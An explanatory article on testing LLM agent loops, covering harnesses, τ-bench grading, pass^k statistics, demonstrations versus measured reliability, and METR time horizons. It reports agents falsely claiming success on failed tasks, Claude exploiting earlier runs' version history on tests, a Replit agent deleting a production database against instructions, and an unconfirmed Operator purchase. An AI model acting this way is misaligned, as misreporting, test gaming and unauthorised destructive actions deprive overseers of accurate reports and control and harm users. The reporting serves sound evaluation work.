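# Language-model agents that work in loops: the effort of testing them, their reliability over many steps, and how they perform in practice

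## What an agent loop is and how one is tested

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take actions. The agent takes an action, such as searching a database, running code, editing a file or sending a payment, then reads the result and acts again until the task is done. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names four common types: coding agents, research agents, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and agents that talk to customers.

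Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, describes agents as typically just models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Getting such an agent to work once is not especially hard, but knowing whether it will work tomorrow for another customer is much harder.

People define "agent" differently, and Willison complained in *Building effective agents*, a blog post about the Anthropic guide, that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, usefully defines an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. Engineers often call that software the harness. An agent's test score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

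### One refund, step by step

A model by itself only turns text into text, and the software around it, called the harness, does everything else. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call (a structured request that names a function and its inputs), the harness runs the function, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. If the output contains no tool call, the loop stops and the user sees the model's message.

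Suppose a customer gives an online shop's agent an email address and an order number and asks for a refund on a $54.04 water bottle. The bottle and the shop's rules come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent must first establish the customer's identity. It may accept returns only for delivered orders, and may issue refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Before changing any records, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. A good run, slightly simplified, takes six steps.

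| Step | What the model outputs | What the harness does | What changes in the shop's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify identity | A call to the customer-lookup tool, with the email address | Runs the lookup, adds the customer's ID to the text | Nothing |
| 2. Look up the order | A call to the order tool | Adds the items, prices, delivery status and payment method | Nothing |
| 3. Check the policy | A call to the policy tool | Adds the rules on returns | Nothing |
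| 4. Ask for consent | A message stating the item, the amount and the card | Shows the message, waits, adds the reply | Nothing |
| 5. Issue the refund | A call to the refund tool, with order, item, amount and card | Runs the tool, adds its result | A refund of $54.04 now exists |
| 6. Confirm | A message that the refund is on its way | Shows the message; ends the run if the customer wants nothing else | Nothing |

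Only step 5 affects the shop's money. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that take actions, and suggests rating each tool's risk based on whether it has write access, whether its effects are reversible, and how much money is at stake. A harness can stop before a risky call and wait for a person to approve it. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Running agents* treats this stop as a pause, and the same run later resumes where it stopped.

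The harness and its tools can also enforce some of the rules. In τ-bench, a call that names a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error. But no tool checks that the customer said yes. That rule exists only in the instructions, so nothing stops a model that skips step 4 from continuing to step 5.

At step 5, the model's only record of the earlier steps is the text that the harness sends it. Codex resends the whole history each time, so the text keeps growing. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. Six steps will not fill it, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls. Bolin describes how Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. The model loses any information that the shorter version omits.

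The loop also halts at step 4, because the message there contains no tool call, and starts again when the customer answers. (OpenAI's documentation calls each of these stretches a "run"; here a run is the whole attempt at the refund.) In τ-bench, the run ends when the simulated customer signals that the conversation is over or when the agent reaches a limit of 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls. Developers set such limits to keep a stuck agent from looping forever. In the ordinary case, however, the loop ends because the model has stopped calling tools, which can happen whether or not the refund went through.

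The pattern of interleaved reasoning and acting goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). In *ReAct*, they prompted a Google model to alternate written thoughts with actions and their results, and it beat specially trained systems on a text game and a simulated shopping site. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the explanation for these gains, attributing them to the similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks, but the loop remained in use.

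### Fixed sequences and chosen paths

A shop could also handle refunds with a structured workflow, in which developers fix the sequence of stages in code and the model works inside each stage. In an agent, by contrast, the model picks the next action. The workflow's code would always look up the customer first and check the delivery status, and it would call the model only to read the request and draft the reply. The workflow cannot skip the identity check, but it also cannot do anything its developers did not foresee.

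The difference matters in the original τ-bench task behind the water bottle example, because hardly anyone would write a fixed branch for the customer's request. The customer wants to return the bottle and also to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts.

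The companies' advice differs slightly here. Anthropic recommends the simplest design that does the job, and workflows for well-defined tasks, which seem to include plain refunds. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of a decision that suits an agent, because it involves exceptions and judgment. Both can be right, depending on how many of the shop's customers resemble the one with the pet bed.

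### What a test checks

To find out whether the refund agent works, a developer gives it the task and checks the result. Each complete attempt is called a run, and its transcript records every message, tool call and result. The outcome is the state of the shop's records at the end of the run, including whether they show a refund of $54.04 to the right card. A grader, which can be code, another language model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded.

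A test suite is a maintained collection of such tasks with their graders. For the shop, it might include a refund the agent should grant, one it should refuse because the parcel has not arrived, and a customer asking about somebody else's order. Developers rerun the suite after each change, partly to catch regressions, which are tasks the agent used to handle but no longer does. Writing good tasks and graders itself takes a lot of work.

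The outcome needs its own name because agents sometimes report success when they have failed. At step 6 the agent says "refunded", but the test has to check the database to confirm that the refund was made. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 public transcripts from the successor to τ-bench, covering eight model families. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 36% ended with a claim of success. The share was 47% in retail tasks, 45% in airline tasks and 3% in telecom tasks.

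Those figures are shares of failures. As a share of all retail runs, the figure is about one in ten, which still leaves many customers waiting for money they won't receive. The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer can check the state of things independently, though one domain is weak evidence. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the closing message, so a run that completed one of two requests, and truthfully reported that one, could be misclassified. A hand check of 200 cases agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

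Newer models still sometimes report success when they have failed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robot arms, GPT-6 Astra reported success on 15% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 on 34% or 27%, depending on the harness. These percentages are based on only about 20 to 40 failures per configuration.

At step 5, the refund tool may return an error, and the model may then announce a refund anyway. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tests for the false announcement separately by giving the model a preset, failed tool result and examining only the report that follows.

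One shortcut is to have another language model read the transcript and judge whether the task got done. Advani tried five judge models with five styles of prompt, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when given the full task specification. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion, but false claims of success contain the same language.

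τ-bench therefore compares the final database with the one correct final database, and also checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts. This is fast and hard to sweet-talk. It is also blind to step 4: an agent that refunds the bottle without asking first leaves the same database behind and passes, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The sample refund test in Anthropic's guide layers several graders for this reason. Code checks that the refund exists and that the agent called the identity, refund and confirmation tools, while a language model assesses tone and clarity.

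### Why a loop is harder to test than an answer

Testing a single answer takes one input, one output and one judgment, but an agent loop can run quite differently each time it is given the same input. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents on the same 500 tasks ten times each, for 60,000 runs in all. An agent's score over the 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between passes, although nothing had been changed. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls randomness in the model's choice of words) to zero did not remove the variation. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small differences then grew into different strategies.

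Scores can vary much more on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which uses real business software, one model's score on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though the software started in the same state each time. Variation also comes from the wording of the task, the outside services that the agent calls, and the grader, according to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025).

Each run also needs a fresh copy of the test environment, because the agent's actions change it. τ-bench, for example, allows one return per delivered order, so a second run against the same database would fail even if the agent made no mistakes. Changes left by earlier runs can also help an agent. Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history from earlier runs.

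An agent can also make mistakes that no later step can repair. The τ-bench shop permits only one exchange per order. In one run, a customer wanted to exchange both a keyboard and a thermostat, but the agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, exchanged one item straight away and could then no longer exchange the other. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make such a mistake.

Finally, there may be several good ways to do a task. The refund agent can read the policy before or after it looks up the order, so a grader that accepts only one sequence will fail good runs. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced, not the steps it took. That seems right for the order of lookups but wrong for the identity check, which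 a shop wants in every run and which Anthropic's own sample test requires.

### Two ways to count repeated runs

Because runs vary, researchers repeat them and report one of two numbers. Let p be the probability that the agent succeeds at one particular task in a single run, and suppose that the runs are independent. Then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. With p = 0.75 and k = 3, the same agent has a pass@k of 98% and a pass^k of 42%.

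pass@k comes from research on code generation, where a program can try several solutions and keep whichever passes the tests. It makes little sense for refunds. Nobody wants three attempts at the customer's money on the understanding that one of them will be correct. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for that kind of work, where each customer gets one run and every run has to be right.

In practice p is unknown, and using the observed success rate in its place biases the results. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this consistently understates pass@k. It also overstates pass^k. The usual correction for pass^k is to calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If three of four runs succeeded, there are four ways to pick three runs, and only one contains only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 25%. Using the observed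 rate would give 42%. The formulas also assume that runs are independent, so they no longer apply if, for example, the payment service is down for an hour and all three runs fail together.

For a whole suite, the correct procedure is to calculate the figure for each task and then average the results. Raising the average success rate to the power k gives a different and often badly wrong answer. Bjarnason and colleagues measured an open coding model, DeepSWE-preview, that solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run on average. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, those figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The figures differ because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. On about 37% of tasks, the difference between the two measured figures, five runs would give a mix of successes and failures.

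## What demonstrations and single cases can show

A demonstration of an agent is usually a recording of one run that went well. It shows that the agent can do the task at least once, with that harness and that wording. Viewers get little idea of how often the agent succeeds, because they rarely learn how many runs came before the good one.

Suppose an agent completes a task half the time and its developers record five runs. The chance that at least one run succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, while the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.5^5, or about 3%. A developer who publishes only the best recording is in effect reporting pass@5.

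| Success rate in a single run | At least one good recording in five | Five good recordings in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |

Given enough attempts, an agent that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds nine times in ten will both almost certainly produce a good recording, so a viewer can't tell from the recording which agent made it. Five successes in a row are about 19 times as likely from the better agent, but at the usual 95% confidence they rule out only success rates below 55%. Ruling out all rates below 99% takes 299 successes in a row.

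Developers also choose which task to show. If an agent completes only 15% of the tasks people give it, a developer who tries 20 different ones has a 96% chance of getting at least one success to film. Someone may have prepared the software beforehand, stepped in when the agent got stuck, or tidied up the result. Earlier models may have failed at the same task for a year. A video also doesn't show whether the success cost $2 or $20,000.

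### When one success is enough

When anyone can check a result completely, one success is enough to establish it, however many attempts failed beforehand. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

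Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore a single success by a mathematician and a model working together. It doesn't show how often they would succeed on other problems of that difficulty, which would take a count of attempts to estimate.

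On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, a rate that applies to that particular list of problems. A video of the ten best proofs would have been much less informative because it would not have shown how often the model succeeded.

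These proofs still need checking. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers have computer-checkable proof code. For the others, a mathematician has to read the argument. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

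Most work that people give to agents is harder to check than a Lean proof. Software comes closest, since developers can run it, but even good tests cover only some of what a program might do.

### Devin after the video

In March 2024 a startup called Cognition introduced Devin, which it presented as a fully autonomous software engineer. A video showed Devin completing a paid job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, without human help. The company also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports and feature requests, about three times the rate of previous systems.

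The AI company Answer.AI then spent a month trying Devin on the company's own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports that of 20 tasks, 14 failed, 3 succeeded and 3 were inconclusive. The first two tasks succeeded. Devin moved data from a Notion database into Google Sheets in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention, and built a planet tracker from instructions sent by phone. If the team had stopped there, it would have reported a perfect record. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, there would have been only a 1.6% chance that the first two both succeeded, so the team probably began with easier tasks.

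Some of the failures would have looked fine in a video. For example, Devin produced a website colour theme that appeared to work until someone tried to change it and found that the colours came from the default theme. Devin also spent more than a day trying to put several applications into a single deployment on a hosting service that does not allow this, and invented features that didn't exist. One team member spent several hours trying to get a feature working with Devin, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

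The team could see no pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. On its list, none of the nine tasks involving existing code succeeded, compared with three of the other eleven, which suggests a pattern. But a split like that would occur by chance about one time in seven, so twenty tasks are too few to tell whether the pattern is real.

Three successes in 20 is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. In a smaller trial, described in *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI, another AI company, got one full success and one partial success from ten tasks, for $212. Both results are surprisingly close to Cognition's 13.86%. Some of that must be coincidence, since the tasks differed and the product had changed. Still, Cognition's figure was a better guide than its video to what users would experience.

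A low success rate did not make Devin worthless, though. By April 2025 the same engineer, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), considered $500 a month a good investment and compared Devin to having three to five interns. It still failed when tasks became slightly more complex, and an engineer still had to finish its work. (Merge records and productivity trials are a better way to measure that kind of value.)

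These trials describe a product from two years ago, and one version's failure is weak evidence that the next will fail. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could operate a robot dog on its own, and it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that Opus 4.7, without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at every task the participants had completed.

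### A compiler written by sixteen agents

Some builders publish much more than a video. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long, could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

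Carlini writes that the demonstration was the latest in a series of attempts. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that could not handle large real projects. No person wrote the compiler's code, but Carlini worked mostly on the tests, the environment and the feedback that the agents received. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in building Linux and kept overwriting each other's fixes, Carlini wrote a new test program. It compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler, so that each agent could look for a different bug.

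The demonstration video used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that complete a build, because the agents' own versions were still buggy. One early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors also needed GCC, because the agents' code for that stage was more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed, and new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

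Anthropic released the compiler's full source history, so outsiders could do their own checks. Chris Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang, compared Anthropic's compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He thought that several design choices aimed at passing the tests, and expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those tests.

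Regehr (2026), a researcher whose group makes tools for finding compiler bugs, tested something close to that prediction. The tools generate random programs and check whether the compiled versions behave correctly. An earlier bug report had found that the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one such tool, Csmith, and 5 of 101 from another, YARPGen. Regehr ran YARPGen repeatedly, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, the compiler mistranslated none of the roughly 200,000 YARPGen programs in an overnight run. Regehr then tested about 200,000 programs from Csmith, which had not been used to find those 11 bugs, and the compiler mistranslated none of those either.

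That counts partly against Lattner's expectation. If the agents had fitted the compiler too closely to its original tests, 11 fixes would hardly have been enough. But the random programs use only a subset of the C language, and Regehr expects more bugs outside that subset. He was impressed but thought people who work on production compilers would not find this one useful even as a prototype.

### A shop that stopped losing money

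An agent that runs a business is harder to check than a compiler, because nobody can replay the same month 200,000 times. In 2025 Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. In the first phase Claude lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

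In the second phase, loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). Newer models ran the shop, with better tools and instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and may have done more harm than good. The customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had also grown tired of pestering the shop for deals. With so many changes at once, it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

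People still did much of the work. They stocked the shelves, approved every purchase and got the agents out of awkward situations with customers.

The shop fared differently when Anthropic offered it to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for a stress test in November 2025. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, covers three weeks and nearly 70 journalists. The older version of the agent gave away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The newer version, with its chief executive, held out until a reporter produced a forged company document and fake board minutes, and then the agents made everything free again.

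The Journal's reporters were trying hard to break the shop, so their result doesn't predict how a shop would do in an ordinary office. It does show that one profitable shop with friendly customers is weak evidence of robustness. Simulations can be repeated in a way that a real shop can't. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has each model run a simulated vending business for a year, five times. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 (± $1,074) and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (± $2,094). But a simulation includes only the customer behavior its designers thought of, which probably rarely extends to forging board minutes.

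### Incidents have no denominator

Demonstrations are selected from successes and incident reports from failures. In 2025 an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, which holds a live system's data, despite instructions not to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this case alongside a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. Both cases show that a written instruction does not reliably stop an agent from taking an action that its tools permit. A developer can act on that without statistics, for example by removing the agent's permission to delete.

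In August 2026, an agent called Luna, which manages a San Francisco shop for Andon Labs, issued an employee repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal. People reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. The word "fired" therefore overstates what the agent did. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that the employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. The shop was making losses, according to Schäfer in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, a German report from September 2026.

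Neither case gives a failure rate. To calculate one, someone would have to count how many databases Replit's agent worked on without deleting them, or how many staffing decisions agents like Luna made without forgetting a policy. If agents carried out a million jobs a day and ruined one in 100,000, they would ruin ten a day, enough to fill the news, even though 99.999% of the jobs went well. A month without reported failures, on the other hand, might mean only that nobody noticed the failures or wanted to publicise them.

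Collecting more reports does not solve this. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes the Journal's vending machine, which failed in a test Anthropic had arranged to find its weaknesses. A count of the database's entries therefore mixes harm to unsuspecting users with deliberate attempts to cause trouble.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has a useful comparison for the distance between a demonstration and a product. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy recalled a perfect drive around Palo Alto in a Waymo self-driving car in about 2014. Self-driving seemed very close then, and more than ten years later Karpathy still did not consider it finished. The reason, Karpathy argued, is a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three,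 and each further nine takes the same amount of work. As a formula:

number of nines = −log₁₀(failure rate)

A refund agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would get 100 of them wrong at 90% reliability (one nine), 10 at 99% (two nines), and 1 at 99.9% (three nines). If Karpathy is right, eliminating the next 9 errors takes as much work as eliminating the first 90, so progress feels slower and slower to the people working on it.

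Karpathy's view that each added nine of reliability takes the same effort is an impression, and he wasn't sure whether five years of work at Tesla had added two nines or three. In *New Paper*, a post about their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they expect each nine to be about as hard as the last for agents too. They also think high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five nines. They present both views as judgments that may prove wrong over time.

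Regehr's repairs to the compiler went much faster than that. On YARPGen's programs, 11 fixes cut the failure rate from about 5% to less than 1 in 67,000 (at 95% confidence), an improvement of more than three nines. This was possible because a computer could generate test programs all night and each failure led to a bug that Codex could fix. The fixes made this compiler more reliable, but they didn't make the agents that wrote it more reliable at writing another one.

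The comparison with cars fits better where unusual situations keep arising that nobody can generate in advance. In Anthropic's shop, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price agreed beforehand. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. A test suite would have been very unlikely to include this case.

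Patel objected that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to solve basic perception, whereas language models already come with a broad understanding of the world. Karpathy only partly agreed, because the models still have many gaps. He also argued that failures in production software can be as serious as a car crash, such as when a security hole exposes millions of people's Social Security numbers. He conceded, however, that software is far easier to change than anything in the physical world.

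A software agent can also easily retry a task, unlike a car at a junction. If an agent is right 90% of the time and a perfect test rejects every wrong result, allowing two attempts raises the success rate to 99%, and allowing three raises it to 99.9%. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent fails some tasks almost every time, so the gain is smaller in practice. An imperfect test also limits how much retries can help. If the test accepts one in ten wrong results, the same agent will still be wrong about 1.1% of the time, even if it retries until a result passes.

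Many software actions are reversible, too. Carlini ran the compiler agents in containers, which are isolated environments on a computer, and kept every change in a version history. One agent accidentally shut down its own loop, but Carlini mentioned no other damage. The agent that deleted the production database was not isolated from the live system in this way. A refund is only partly reversible, since the shop can correct its records but may not get the money back.

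Human review also helps, and Rabanser and colleagues say it earns an agent a reliability "discount". Karpathy, who doesn't claim to know the details at Waymo, suspects that driverless cars similarly depend on remote operators: "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". The people who approved the shop's purchases and carried out Luna's dismissal were in a similar position. This work takes people's time, which limits how far it can grow. The engineer who compared Devin to interns put the maximum at about five per person, because someone still had to finish what each one started.

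## Mathematical models of success over many steps

Karpathy's nines describe whole tasks. An agent does a task in steps, though, and even a small chance of error at each step can make the whole task likely to fail. The simplest model assumes that the agent gets every step right with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the run. The agent then completes a task of n steps with probability

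success over n steps = p^n

This looks like the formula for pass^k, but it multiplies the steps within one run, whereas pass^k multiplies whole runs.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes the six-step refund 94% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100). To find how many steps it can manage with a success rate of s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

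n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds or fails independently, an agent with a 99% success rate per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. To complete a 100-step task 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9%, at each step.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 1 |
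| 95% | 0.6% | 14 | 2 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues from this formula that once an agent is fairly accurate, small gains per step greatly lengthen the tasks it can complete, although people usually take the formula as bad news for agents because errors compound. When errors are rare, the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without error is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate per step, so halving the failure rate doubles that number. For example, improving from about 98.9% to 99.5% accuracy per step raises it from 64 to 128.

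Someone who tested only single steps would see progress slow down, even if the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time kept doubling at a steady pace. As that length doubles from 1 step to 2, 4 and so on up to 64, the required per-step success rate rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%.

All three assumptions are somewhat wrong, and they don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. For example, steps differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets 19 steps right 99.9% of the time and a twentieth step right half the time. Its average success rate is 97.4% per step, which would give a 59% chance of completing all 20 steps, but its actual chance is 49%. For a given average, uneven steps always lower the chance of completing the task.

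Errors that cluster in certain runs have the opposite effect. If an agent gets every step right in half of its runs and 90% of steps right in the other half, it averages 95% per step. The formula gives 36% over 20 steps, but the agent actually completes 56% of its runs, because many of the errors fall in runs that had already failed. Sinha and colleagues also found in experiments that a model's own earlier mistakes can make it more error-prone, which is one way for errors to cluster.

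Agents can also recover from many mistakes. The refund agent may open the wrong order, notice that the water bottle isn't in it and look again. This kind of recovery probably matters more than the other two complications, and developers can design agents to do it more often.

### Adding a checker

Suppose a checker inspects each step before it takes effect. It catches 90% of errors and never rejects correct work, and the harness makes the agent redo a rejected step until the checker accepts it. For an agent that gets 95% of steps right, each attempt at a step then ends in one of these ways:

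- The attempt is right and the checker accepts it (95%).
- The attempt is wrong and the checker catches it, so the agent tries again (4.5%).
- The attempt is wrong and the checker accepts it (0.5%).

Rejected attempts only lead to more attempts, so what counts is the share of accepted attempts that are right. If c is the share of errors that the checker catches, this share is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)) = 0.95 / 0.955 = 99.5%

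With checks and retries, the agent's success rate on a 20-step task rises from 36% to about 90%. This requires only about one extra attempt per task, plus the checks themselves. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 14 steps to 132.

A real checker will usually do worse than this. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time, for the same agent and the same 20 steps.

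| Checker | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Catches 90% of errors, no false alarms, unlimited retries | 90% |
| Catches only 50% of errors | 59% |
| Catches 90%, but also rejects 10% of correct work | 89% |
| Catches 90%, rejects 10% of correct work, and the run fails after two rejections of a step | 60% |
| Catches 90%, but half of the agent's errors recur on every retry | 57% |

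False alarms do little harm when retries are unlimited, because the agent redoes the work, but they do much more when the harness gives up after a second rejection.

The last row covers correlated errors. On 2.5% of steps, the agent is assumed to make the same mistake on every attempt, perhaps because it has misread the shop's policy. Retrying can't fix such a step and may eventually get the mistake past the checker. If the checker misses each wrong attempt independently 10% of the time, the mistake has a 65% chance of being accepted within ten attempts. It would be better for the agent to stop after two or three rejections and ask a person.

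A checker may also make the same mistake as the agent, especially if both use the same model. Code that runs a program's tests might catch 90% of errors, but Advani's judge models, which read transcripts and did little better than guessing, would catch far fewer. A checker can prevent a wrong payment if it inspects the refund before step 5, but afterwards it can only report the error.

### METR's time horizons

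Real tasks don't divide into equal, countable steps. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method and lists the results.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. METR then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. Written in terms of the length t itself, the curve is

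success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original estimates were 15 minutes and 59 minutes.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people METR hires don't know the project. METR suggests comparing them to a new employee or a freelancer. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic grading.

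In January 2026, METR released a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, with new estimates for 14 models. The table gives some of these estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
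| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. It corrected a mistake in its calculations that March, so its current figures may differ somewhat.

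The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The other lengths are estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

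That was the last model METR added to the original chart, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as increasingly hard to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success requires judgment. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

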